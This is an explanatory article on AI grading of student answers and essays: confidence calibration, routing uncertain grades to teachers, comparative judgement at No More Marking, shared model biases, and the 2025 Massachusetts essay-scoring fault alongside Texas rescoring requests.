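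Temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence when there are only two possible grades, but it can change the order when there are three or more.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on image and document classifiers. It reduced ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent in one 110-layer image classifier. To find *T*, a developer tries different values on graded examples held out of training and keeps the one that calibrates best. That value is reliable only if the new cases come from the same mix as those examples.

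### Confidence after rescaling

Cong and colleagues rescaled the confidence scores with Platt scaling before comparing them, and the scores from repeated runs then had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Platt scaling is similar to temperature scaling but fits two parameters instead of one. The study used one model, gpt-oss-20b, and 4,562 answers from SciEntsBank, with a tenth of the answers used to fit the scaling and the rest for testing.

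They also tested a combined score, in which a random forest, a program that learns from labelled examples, used the three confidence scores and the length of a student's answer to predict whether the answer was correct. Another version added a measure of ambiguity, based on whether humans had given the same mark to answers with similar wording. For each group of similar answers, the measure is 0 if all the marks agree, 0.72 if eight out of ten answers were marked correct, and 1 if half were.

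The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The last column gives the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions. Lower is better for all three measures.

| Source of confidence | Brier score | ECE | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Token probability | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
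| Repeated runs | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Combined, without ambiguity | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Combined, with ambiguity | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

Rescaling probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. If a model gives nearly every verdict a confidence of 1 and 78 per cent of them are right, its ECE is about 0.22. Changing all those 1s to 0.78 brings ECE close to 0 without making errors easier to find. A low ECE after rescaling is therefore a weak reason to run the model repeatedly. The two studies also produced their runs differently. Cong and colleagues raised the randomness setting from one run to the next, which may have produced more varied verdicts.

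The combined score with ambiguity was the best at finding errors. When Cong and colleagues set aside the 40 per cent of answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest was about 90 per cent, compared with 70.4 per cent for all answers. For every 100 answers, a teacher would review 40 and find about 24 wrong grades, and about six would remain among the 60 accepted.

That is much higher coverage than Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found on SciEntsBank at the same error rate, but the random forest had the advantage of training on about 456 human-marked answers from the same set as the test answers. A teacher with a new question would have to mark some answers before using the model.

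The ambiguity measure may also be high for answers that are easy to grade, because Cong and colleagues grouped the answers without looking at the questions. "It gets bigger" could be right for one question and wrong for another, which would make its group look ambiguous even though teachers could easily grade both answers. The measure can still improve routing, but a high value doesn't mean that experts would disagree.

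A school that uses repeated runs also has to decide how to count them. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of doing so on 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with five runs per answer. On average, the best was entropy, which measures how widely the marks are spread, but its advantage over using the share of the most common mark was tiny. If five runs give 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, or 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the most common mark has a share of 60 per cent either way, but the second set has higher entropy because its other two marks differ from each other.

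The best method varied more from question to question than between models or prompts. Li and colleagues looked closely at the models that graded best and worst. For the best, Gemini 3 Flash, comparing the explanations from each run was more useful than comparing the marks, perhaps because its explanations were more coherent. The study did not test asking models for their confidence or reading token probabilities, so it cannot show whether repeated runs are worth the extra cost.

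Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, used 20 runs per answer, which allows a much finer choice of threshold than five runs. Their data were 46 students' answers to 130 open questions and coding exercises from five assignments. They set the threshold on the first assignment and kept it for the other four. In their simulation, replacing the uncertain grades with human graders' scores improved accuracy and took 40 to 90 per cent less time than grading everything by hand.

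Taking the most common grade from 20 runs reduced the models' tendency to mark too low but did not remove it. Korthals and colleagues suggest that large reasoning models such as GPT-5 might make human review unnecessary. Most of the models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared are older or much smaller than today's best, so current models may allow higher coverage. A school could test a current model on answers it has already graded before deciding how much to review.

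### CHiL(L)Grader and learning from corrections

A teacher who corrects doubtful grades also produces new training examples. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, March 2026) presents a system that uses these examples. The system runs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model that the researchers trained further on graded answers.

To grade an answer, the program calculates how likely the model is to write each possible grade. It applies temperature scaling, then assigns the most probable grade and uses that grade's probability as the confidence score. Answers that score below the threshold go to a teacher. After each batch, the program trains the model on the teacher's corrections and fits a new temperature. In the paper's example, the model grades an answer 3 out of 5 with 40 per cent confidence, and the teacher changes the grade to 4. The retrained model grades a similar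 answer 4 with 80 per cent confidence, so the teacher doesn't need to review it.

Training a model only on corrections can ruin it, because it may lose what it learned before. In one trial with a different language model, QWK fell from 0.863 to 0.025. Raikote and colleagues therefore mix the corrections with older answers to similar questions.

The researchers used stored grades in place of teachers' corrections, so the results do not include mistakes that teachers would make during review. They tested on three datasets: DAMI, which has answers from a master's course in data mining, with maximum grades of 5, 8 or 10; SciEntsBank, with grades from 0 to 4; and EngSAF, from engineering courses, with grades from 0 to 2.

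According to the paper's abstract, the system automatically graded 35 to 65 per cent of answers at a QWK of 0.80 or above, which the authors consider expert level. The results below are for the batches graded after at least one round of corrections.

| Dataset and batch | Coverage | QWK, accepted grades | QWK, model's grades in the review queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMI, second | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
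| SciEntsBank, second | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| SciEntsBank, third | 43.2% | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| SciEntsBank, fourth | 47.5% | 0.715 | 0.501 |
| EngSAF, second | 92.2% | 0.693 | 0.070 |
| EngSAF, third | 93.1% | 0.662 | 0.049 |
| EngSAF, fourth, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| EngSAF, fourth, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |

Only two rows reach 0.80, with coverage of 35.1 and 44.6 per cent, and no dataset reached it at 65 per cent. The range in the abstract matches the 35 to 65 per cent coverage that Raikote and colleagues typically aimed for when they chose thresholds.

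SciEntsBank never reached 0.80, probably because all its test questions were new to the model, whereas DAMI and EngSAF mixed new questions with familiar ones. The difference in coverage between DAMI and EngSAF is weaker evidence about the material, because their thresholds also differed. EngSAF reached 0.80 only after the researchers raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, which halved its coverage.

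### What the accepted grades were like

The abstract also reports a QWK gap of 0.347 between accepted and rejected grades, which comes from the second DAMI batch alone. In that batch, the system accepted 46 grades and rejected 85, sending those answers for review. The routing clearly helped, since accepted grades were off by 0.7 marks on average, compared with 2.2 for rejected grades, and 69 of the 85 rejected grades were wrong.

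The accepted grades were still often slightly wrong. The paper's breakdown by question type shows that 37 of the 131 grades in the batch matched the stored grade exactly. Sixteen of these were in the queue, so 21 of the 46 accepted grades (46 per cent) were exact matches. Another 20 accepted grades were one mark out or less, and five were further off. QWK can still be as high as 0.882 because an error of one mark lowers it only slightly when grades run up to 10, though such an error could matter to a student one mark below a pass.

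The benefit of learning from corrections is also smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Raikote and colleagues report that QWK on the accepted DAMI answers rose from 0.458 to 0.882 after one round of corrections, but over the whole batch it rose only from 0.365 to 0.474 on new questions and from 0.705 to 0.719 on familiar ones. The share of exact matches on familiar questions fell from 42 to 30 per cent. On SciEntsBank, whole-batch QWK rose from 0.305 to 0.619 over four batches, which is better evidence of learning, although the batches may have differed in difficulty.

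On SciEntsBank, the QWK of accepted grades fell from 0.764 in the second batch to 0.410 in the third, then rose to 0.715 in the fourth, while coverage increased slowly. A teacher who saw only the review queue would have had no direct way to notice the drop, but an audit sample of accepted grades could have revealed it.

She would also need such a sample for calibration. The program fits each new temperature on the accepted grades. In the experiment it could compare those grades with stored ones, but in a real exam nobody would have checked them. Raikote and colleagues say that their framework would need no changes for use with teachers, but someone would have to grade at least some accepted answers for the program to make this comparison.

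### CHiLLER and the spring 2025 exam

In November 2026, Raikote and colleagues presented CHiLLER, a version of the system that a university can run on its own computers. It uses the same small language model to grade and a larger one to write feedback based on the lecture material. The teacher sees the suggested grade and the words that influenced it most, so her review is not blind.

The researchers tested it by replaying the data mining course's spring 2025 exam, which had 976 graded answers. They had already trained the model on exams from 2021 to 2023. They trained it further on 657 of the new answers, used 139 for validation and to fit the temperature, and tested it on the remaining 180. They defined a large error as a grade at least two marks away from the teacher's. The counts of wrong grades in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

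| Threshold | Sent to the teacher | Wrong grades in the queue | Large errors in the queue | Accepted | Wrong grades accepted | Large errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 46 | 12 |
| 0.45 | 19 | 12 | 8 | 161 | 34 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 19 | 9 | 151 | 27 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 29 | 11 | 127 | 17 | 1 |

At the chosen threshold of 0.50, 29 answers went to the teacher, and nine of the 12 large grading errors were among them. The large-error rate was 31 per cent for these answers (9 of 29) and 2 per cent for accepted grades (3 of 151). This difference is too big to be due to chance, but 12 large errors are too few to estimate precisely what share the threshold catches. On similar exams, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent.

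Routing was less effective against small errors. Only 19 of the 46 wrong grades went to the teacher, and 24 of the 27 she did not see were off by one mark. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would have sent her 24 more answers and caught ten more wrong grades, two of them large errors.

The 29 answers are also only a small part of the grading that the system needs from a teacher. To use the system as it was tested, she would first have to grade the 796 answers used for training and validation. With the 29 from the queue, she would grade 825 of the 976 answers, or 85 per cent. Raikote and colleagues describe the first batch as small, but they don't report how the system does with fewer graded answers. The method would save far more time if thousands of students answered the same questions.

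### How calibration varied between courses and exams

Raikote and colleagues could not avoid this grading by reusing a temperature fitted on earlier editions of the course, because it left the model overconfident on the 2025 exam. Although the course was the same, the exam and the students had changed.

The best temperature also varied between subjects in the CHiL(L)Grader study, from 1.170 for SciEntsBank and 1.816 for EngSAF to 0.337 for DAMI. A temperature below 1 means that the DAMI confidence scores had been too low, although the paper describes models of this kind as heavily overconfident. Scaling reduced ECE from 0.270 to 0.094 on DAMI and from 0.097 to 0.046 on EngSAF, but only from 0.089 to 0.084 on SciEntsBank. A teacher who used the EngSAF temperature for DAMI, the data mining course, would have lowered confidence scores that needed raising, and might have had to review most of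 the exam herself.

Token probabilities and self-reported confidence need only one run, so they cost less than repeated runs, but the difference is small for a single exam. At the October 2026 prices that Raikote and colleagues quote, grading all 976 answers with GPT-5.4 would cost $0.58 for one run and $2.90 for five, excluding any charge for reasoning. The teacher's time for grading calibration answers is likely to cost much more.

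Even if a model is well calibrated on ordinary answers, an answer written to mislead it could receive a wrong grade with high confidence.

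## Sending experts the cases where two judgements disagree

A second judge can catch some of the wrong grades that a model gives with high confidence. University essays are a hard test of this method because even experienced examiners often disagree on their grades.

OpRaise, a research project led from Cambridge, published such a test in May 2026 in *AI in University Assessment*. 125 psychology students at three British universities volunteered 761 essays that examiners had already marked out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked them too. The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model, chose the best on a sample of 153 essays, and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

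British universities group marks into classes: a first (70 or above), an upper second (60 to 69), a lower second (50 to 59), a third (40 to 49) and a fail. The table compares the combined mark with the examiners' mark.

| University | Essays | Same class | Average gap in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

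Over all 761 essays, the models and the examiners chose the same class about 44 per cent of the time.

### The pull towards middle marks

The models gave too many middling marks. When examiners gave an essay 75, every model's mark was several points lower on average, and when they gave it 50, every model's mark was several points higher. Models and examiners agreed on average in the upper 50s to low 60s.

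A second human marker would also produce some of this pattern. Suppose marks average 62, and two examiners' marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6. Essays that one examiner marks at 75 will average about 70 from the other (62 + 0.6 × 13), because some of the 75s were generous. The models' marks were also less spread out than the examiners', which is better evidence of a real pull. On a scale where 1 means the same spread, the models scored between 0.47 and 0.82.

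Errors at the top and bottom matter because they can change a student's class. A student whose essay deserves 72 but gets 67 loses a first, and one whose essay deserves 37 but gets 43 passes instead of failing. The pull towards the middle does less harm at the boundary between upper and lower seconds, because 60 is close to the point where models and examiners agree.

The pull toward middling marks may also explain why the models did best at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* notes that marks there had the narrowest range. A model that gives nearly everyone a middling mark will look accurate if most students deserve one.

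### Why repeated runs and extra models miss these errors

The researchers had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days. The marks were identical for 99 per cent of essays with Gemini, 98 per cent with Claude and 84 per cent with GPT-5.4. If an essay deserves 75 and Claude gives it 68 every time, confidence based on repeated runs will be 1 and no expert will see it. The researchers had set the models' randomness to its minimum. A higher setting would make the marks vary more, but probably around 68.

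Using different models helps only a little. If a university accepted the class whenever all three models agreed and sent the other essays to examiners, more than a fifth of the accepted classes would differ from the examiners'. The models agreed on 56 per cent of the essays, but their combined mark matched the examiners' class for only 44 per cent of all essays. Even if all those matches were among the unanimous essays, the models would have agreed on a different class from the examiners for 12 per cent of all essays.

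It would probably be worse in practice. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), which appears to analyse the same essays, found that the models agreed with one another most at the university where they were least accurate.

### Using the model to check the examiner

OpRaise's advisory board agreed that humans must keep final authority over marks. In one arrangement the researchers describe, an examiner and a model mark the essay independently, and the essay gets another human review if their marks differ widely. The examiner should mark without seeing the model's mark, as in Texas.

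The researchers did not test this arrangement or say how large a gap should send an essay to an expert. If the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, the reported averages suggest that a limit of 10 marks would send experts roughly 12 per cent of essays at Cambridge and Nottingham, and roughly 34 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan.

Many of these would be false alarms, caused by the model's tendency to score towards the middle. An examiner who correctly gives 82 to an outstanding essay may face a review because the model gave it 70. If she is tired and gives 66 to an essay that deserves 75, the model's 68 will seem to confirm her mistake. A university could reduce the false alarms by using past essays to work out what the model usually gives when examiners give 82, and measuring the gap from that figure.

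### How comparative judgement combines teachers and AI

No More Marking, a British company that sells assessment services to schools, uses disagreement the other way round, with language models doing most of the judging and teachers checking them. The company first asked models to mark each script separately, but it found some of the marks baffling. In 2025 it began using models for comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two scripts and chooses the better one.

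A statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. In the usual version, if two scripts have quality *a* and *b*, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Two scripts of equal quality each have a 0.50 probability of being chosen. The better script's probability rises to 0.73 if it is better by 1 unit and to 0.95 if it is better by 3 units. The program finds the qualities that best fit all the choices, then converts them to a more familiar scale. No More Marking's scale runs from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40.

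No More Marking recommends that AI make 90 per cent of the choices and teachers 10 per cent. According to *So, can AI assess writing?*, its account of the first trial, AI then judges each script 18 times on average and teachers judge it twice.

After calculating the scores, the company checks each teacher's choice against them. If a teacher preferred a script that scored 520 to one that scored 545, the disagreement is 25 points. No More Marking explained to a reader that the scores include the AI's choices as well as the teachers', so the comparison slightly favours the AI.

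| Assessment | Scripts | Teachers' choices | Agreement with the scores | Disagreements above 80 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 7 (ages 11–12), first trial | 5,251 | 3,640 | 81% | not given |
| Year 6 (ages 10–11) | 3,851 | 3,825 | 82% | 21 |
| Years 7 to 9 (ages 11–14) | about 70,000 | 133,983 | 83% | 324 |

The Year 6 figures come from No More Marking's *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?* and those for Years 7 to 9 from its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*. For comparison, two humans choose the same script about 85 per cent of the time, according to *The black box of AI assessment*, an April 2026 article by Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive.

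### Who was right when they disagreed

The company reviewed the ten largest disagreements in its first trial and blamed human error for all of them. Some teachers had clicked the wrong button. Others had marked down good writing because the handwriting was poor, and some of them accepted on review that the AI was probably right. The company also attributed all the very large disagreements in later assessments to human error.

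By February 2026, however, No More Marking had acknowledged in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that its software sometimes improves a pupil's writing when it transcribes the handwriting, which can lead to a wrong judgement. The company counts this as a transcription error and says it has found no major error in the judging itself, but the pupil's score is wrong either way.

No More Marking's *What to do if you spot an AI error*, a help page from March 2026, also mentions a small number of genuine judging errors, typically on unusual responses such as a few lines where the task called for an essay. The company does not use AI to judge Year 1 writing (ages five to six), because the handwriting is so hard to read.

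The company has an interest in these findings, and it does not say whether its reviewers knew which choice was the AI's when they judged the scripts. It publishes some of the pairs, so readers can judge those themselves. A stronger test would give outside teachers a random selection of disagreements to judge blind from the original handwriting, because teachers reading only a transcript could miss errors in it. The test should also include medium-sized gaps. In Years 7 to 9, about 2,000 disagreements were between 45 and 80 points, and the company has not reported which judgements were right in those cases.

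*Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that when model and human grades differed in university astronomy, the human graders had mostly overlooked real errors. But in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the model often found a real mistake and then deducted too much for it by the teaching assistants' standards, because the rubric left it debatable whether an error was major or minor. On one part of a problem, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 93 per cent of solutions, while the model agreed with each group on only 33 per cent.

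### What two teacher views can catch

No More Marking tells schools to check two reports. One lists the disagreements between AI and teachers in order of size. The other highlights in red any script with a high infit, a statistic that shows how far the choices about a script depart from what its score predicts. The usual formula is

infit = Σ(*x* − *P*)² / Σ*P*(1 − *P*)

where *x* is 1 if the script won a comparison and 0 if it lost, and *P* is its predicted probability of winning. Suppose two scripts each face two weak opponents (*P* = 0.9) and two strong ones (*P* = 0.1). The first beats both weak opponents and loses to both strong ones, so its infit is 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11. The second loses to a weak opponent and beats a strong one, so its infit is 1.64 / 0.36 = 4.6. Both won two comparisons and have the same score, but the second needs a closer look.

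A typical secondary school has about four red scripts, and most are not AI errors. The help page also says that every AI error should produce a red flag. This is too optimistic, because if all the AI judgements of a script rely on the same faulty transcript, they will agree, and only the teachers' two views can contradict them.

Suppose a script deserves 500 but a faulty transcript raises its score to 540. A teacher who judges correctly will contradict that score only if the other script scored between 500 and 540. If scores follow a bell curve around 500 with a standard deviation of 40, 34 per cent of scripts fall in that range, so two such comparisons have a 57 per cent chance of producing at least one disagreement. Even then, the recorded gap will be less than 40 points, which looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. But a 40-point error is large, since the company equated a gain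 of 12 points with 11 months of progress in the Year 6 assessment.

More teacher views would catch more of these errors. A commenter on the February article said their school planned to use AI for no more than half the judgements of its young writers, partly for this reason.

The company has a different system for practice papers in GCSE English, the national exam that pupils in England take at 16. It piloted this system in 14 schools in summer 2026. According to No More Marking's *Double Marker*, AI ranks all the scripts by comparative judgement, and teachers mark a sample with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's marks. The program uses the teachers' marks to adjust the AI's scale. If a teacher's mark is very different from the AI's, a senior marker decides. The company has not published how many marks it flagged or how often the senior marker changed the AI's. A script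 outside the sample has no teacher's mark, so this check cannot flag it.

### Comparing answers from different students

The second judgement can also come from comparing a student's answer with other students' answers. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) propose such a check. After a model has graded every answer to a question, the program divides the answers at random into small groups. An audit agent compares the answers, scores and reasons within each group. It flags similar reasoning that earned different scores, scores that don't fit the rubric, and grades with low confidence. The program then regroups the answers and repeats the check. Finally, it merges duplicate flags and ranks them in a review queue for the instructor.

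Suppose two students prove a formula by induction and both forget to check the first case. One gets 8 out of 10 and the other gets 5. Each score might look reasonable alone, but the audit agent can detect the inconsistency if both answers are in the same group.

When *N* answers are split into equal groups of *c*, the chance that two particular answers share a group in one round is (*c* − 1) / (*N* − 1). The study's exam had 28 submissions, so in groups of seven the chance is 6 in 27, or 22 per cent. The chance that the two answers share a group at least once is 72 per cent after five rounds and 95 per cent after 12. With 300 answers in groups of about seven, reaching 95 per cent would take nearly 150 rounds. For a large class, it would be better to group answers by the method the student used, so that similar answers are together from the first round.

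Sapkota and Murshed tested only the grading, not the check, so nobody knows how many of the check's flags would be justified. Six model configurations graded the seven questions with a strict prompt and then with a more generous one. The generous prompt brought all six closer to the human grades. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the exam total fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points.

That result also shows a limit of the proposed check. If the strict prompt leads a model to give every incomplete proof 3 out of 10 when the instructor would give 6, the scores are consistent, and an audit agent that applies the rubric just as strictly will not flag them.

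### When both judges share a bias

When models share a consistent error, there is no contradiction to detect, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often language models repeat the errors of decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They took 84 of the most confident errors by a decision model called Jev, on material that included learners' essays and chatbot replies, and looked at the verdicts of three language models on the same cases. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96 per cent) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. With a second decision model, the figure was 87 per cent. Some of the errors are debatable, because human raters had often disagreed about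 those cases.

The learners' essays show one form of shared bias. In the human ratings, 36 per cent of scores were at the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4 per cent for Jev and the three language models. Rounding exaggerates the difference, since nearly half the human averages fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. Still, a school that used one of these models to check another would mostly find them agreeing on scores that were too low.

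Better models won't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. The OpRaise models came from three developers but still all tended to give middle marks. They also gave higher marks to longer essays with more varied vocabulary, though the examiners' marks had almost no relation to these features. An examiner's mark is therefore a better check on such a model than another model's mark.

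A second model can still help if it does the job differently. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a language model graded students while it questioned them in a chat. Claude Fable 5, from a different model family, later graded 40 of the finished transcripts with the same rules, and only 35 per cent of its grades matched the first model's. The comparison suggested that the first model had awarded the top grade too easily, because it gave students too much credit for points that its own detailed follow-up questions had drawn out. The researchers then graded ten cases without seeing the machine's grades, and they also disagreed with each other. This was partly because one averaged the grades for the parts of the exam, while the other used the weakest part, as the policy required. Using the same rule halved their disagreement.

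A human and a model can also share a bias, for example if both follow a rubric that overlooks a valid method. Finding this bias requires auditing a sample of the cases where they agree.

### How much human work this saves

In the OpRaise proposal an examiner still marks every essay, so any saving depends on how many examiners read each essay now. If two examiners read everything, 100 essays take 200 readings. With a model as the second marker and a limit of 10 marks, the estimates above give about 112 readings at Cambridge and 134 at Manchester Metropolitan, savings of 44 and 33 per cent. If only one examiner reads each essay now, the model adds about 12 readings at Cambridge or 34 at Manchester Metropolitan, though the extra work might be worthwhile.

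In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) argue that current models are already reliable second markers. All three work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the data. In English, two examiners agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.65, while the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 0.75 with the two of them. This is encouraging but rests on only eight questions. A second marker is there to catch the first marker's errors, and the study did not measure how many the models would catch.

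No More Marking's method saves much more time, because teachers choose between two scripts instead of marking them. The company says that 30 essays take two hours to mark with a rubric and six minutes with AI-assisted comparative judgement. The teacher must make 30 choices for each essay to be viewed twice, so six minutes allows 12 seconds per choice. But the company's home page gives 27 to 34 seconds per choice, which makes the total 14 to 17 minutes, still a saving of more than 85 per cent. If the school also requires a teacher to mark every essay, she needs the original two hours as well.

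## Errors found after provisional scoring in Massachusetts and Texas

A second judgement can also come from someone who knows the student. In July 2025, a schoolteacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed test scores that did not fit the essays, and about 1,400 essays across the state turned out to be wrongly scored. In Texas, schools and parents can ask for a human to rescore a written answer, and they made far more of these requests in 2026 than in earlier years.

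The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) is responsible for the state's tests, known as MCAS, and its testing contractor is Cognia. According to DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, an engine gives every essay in grades 3 to 8 its first score, and trained scorers read 10 per cent of the essays as a check. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay. The engine is a trained scoring program like the one in Texas. Essays that the engine cannot score go to a person, but DESE does not describe doing the same with essays that the engine scores with low confidence.

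Massachusetts had tested the method years earlier. A report to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) described "very high rates of agreement" between an engine and expert scorers on one essay question from 2017. In a larger study, the engine rescored nearly 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests. Both studies were done after official scoring had ended, so they could show how closely an engine's scores match people's, but not what happens when something goes wrong during live scoring.

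### What happened in Lowell

Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that in mid-July a teacher at Reilly Elementary School told the principal and district leaders that some scores looked wrong. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found that two essay scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two. A third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

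The newsletter of the education software vendor ClassCloud suggests that the pupil was in third grade. If so, the test had 44 points, and that one error would have taken away 14 per cent of them.

After DESE received Lowell's report, Cognia investigated and arranged for the affected essays to be rescored. DESE says that the score distributions of some randomly selected batches were also rechecked, and that the problem was resolved by early August. It described the cause to Boston.com only as "a technical issue".

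Without knowing the cause, we cannot tell whether a confidence threshold would have caught these essays. If, for example, a file transfer fault had cut some of them off after the first few words, zero would have been the correct score for the text the engine received, and the engine would probably have assigned it with high confidence.

DESE credited the discovery to its discrepancy period, when districts can report problems with preliminary results. But *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), DESE's June slides for schools, lists the period as 6 to 11 August, for problems such as wrong student numbers and missing results. The slides do not mention doubtful essay scores. Lowell reported the problem about three weeks before the period opened, so DESE may have been using the term loosely for the whole summer.

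The slides also listed essays under "hand-scored items", although an engine scored most of them. A teacher who relied on that label would have had no reason to suspect a software fault.

### Ten essays per district, or one or two

DESE said the problem affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or on average one or two students in each of 145 districts. These figures are inconsistent, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. Some students wrote two essays, but even if every affected student had two affected essays, that would be 700 students, or almost five per district.

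"One or two" could still describe a typical district if a few districts had most of the errors. For example, 140 districts with an average of 1.5 essays each would account for 210, leaving 1,190 for the other five. A count for each district would show whether the errors were concentrated in this way. It would also help explain the fault, since a cluster in five districts would suggest that they had something in common, such as the day they tested.

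### Why average agreement can hide such errors

The 1,400 essays were 0.19 per cent of the total. If the human check covered a random 10 per cent of all 750,000 essays, scorers should have read about 75,000, including about 140 of the faulty ones.

The table shows how little those 140 essays would have changed the usual statistics. In this hypothetical case, the engine and human normally agree exactly on 70 per cent of essays, with a mean squared difference of 0.6 and a variance of 2 for each set of scores. All 140 essays get a zero instead of a six, the largest possible error.

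| Statistic for the 75,000 checked essays | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Essays with a gap of four points or more | 20 | 160 |

The changes in the first two rows are no bigger than the ordinary difference between two essay questions, so nobody would stop a scoring operation over them. The last row would be hard to overlook, and one person could read all 160 essays in a day or two.

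DESE told Boston.com that the human check is meant to compare scores and look for discrepancies. This does not show whether anyone read the individual essays whose two scores were far apart. If most of the 1,400 errors were small, like two of the three in Lowell, there may have been few large gaps to find. But if the state had 44 or more large errors, a random tenth of the essays would have a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one.

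Tracking agreement by day could also have exposed the fault. DESE called it temporary, so the errors may have been clustered. If all 1,400 were among 7,000 essays that the engine scored on the same day, exact agreement for that day would have fallen from 70 to about 56 per cent, while the figure for the whole season would barely have changed. The daily drop would have been clear from the 700 or so essays checked.

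Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10 per cent of essays may not yet be enough for results with such high stakes. If the share had been doubled, humans would have checked about 280 of the faulty essays and left the other 1,120 unchecked. Investigating every large gap between human and machine scores in the existing sample would probably have found more of them, because one such essay can lead investigators to the rest.

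A program could also look for suspicious scores among the unchecked essays. In 2025, third graders could earn 34 points on questions with fixed answers. A pupil who earns 30 of those points but gets a zero on a full-length essay is unusual enough to justify having a person read the essay, regardless of the engine's confidence. Some of these zeros will be correct because the pupil wrote off topic, but the check needs only scores that the state already has.

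Texas's checks could miss the same kind of error. In 2024 every question met the Texas Education Agency's criteria on the random sample as a whole, but a fault the size of the one in Massachusetts would hardly have affected that result.

### What changed in Massachusetts afterwards

DESE's notices to schools give no sign of a new safeguard. The headings of its *Student Assessment Updates* from November 2025 to November 2026 mention no change to essay scoring or to the share of essays that humans check, although one from December 2025 reads only "MCAS English Language Arts (ELA) Updates". Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised MCAS Grades 3–8 ELA Tests*, last updated on 19 November 2026, gives the share of answers that humans check only as "a percentage".

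The reporting process stayed much the same. DESE's *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026) lists student numbers, accommodations, participation and duplicate records as the problems that districts can report in August, but it still has no separate category for doubtful essay scores.

Schools received the 2026 essay scores around 18 June and had until 10 August to report discrepancies, but most of that period fell in the summer holidays. Under DESE's *2026 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2026), anything reported later does not enter the official results. A new portal for families opened on 14 August, four days after the deadline, so parents who first saw a surprising result there could not report it in time.

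From 2027, pupils in grades 3 to 5 will write two answers of one or two paragraphs instead of essays. An engine and human scorers will still share the scoring, but schools will not see what individual pupils wrote, so a teacher in Lowell could not repeat the 2025 discovery. In grades 6 to 8, schools will still see essays when the state releases the question. Even in 2025, schools could see only about half of the essays in grades 3 to 8, so no teacher could have found a fault confined to an unreleased question.

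DESE plans to publish sample answers for each score. These will help teachers understand the rubric, but teachers won't be able to tell from them that a particular pupil's six became a zero. If schools can no longer see their pupils' work, the state needs to do the checking that the teacher did, starting with full-length answers that score zero.

### Rescoring requests in Texas

Texas received 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on its reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). Human scorers carried out all the reviews. In 2026 they raised more than 13,300 scores, about twice as many as the year before. Of the scores raised in 2026, the computer had originally given 58 per cent and humans 42 per cent.

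Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that districts had rarely asked for rescoring in the past, and that superintendents and the media had since publicized the option. The increase therefore does not mean that scoring got worse.

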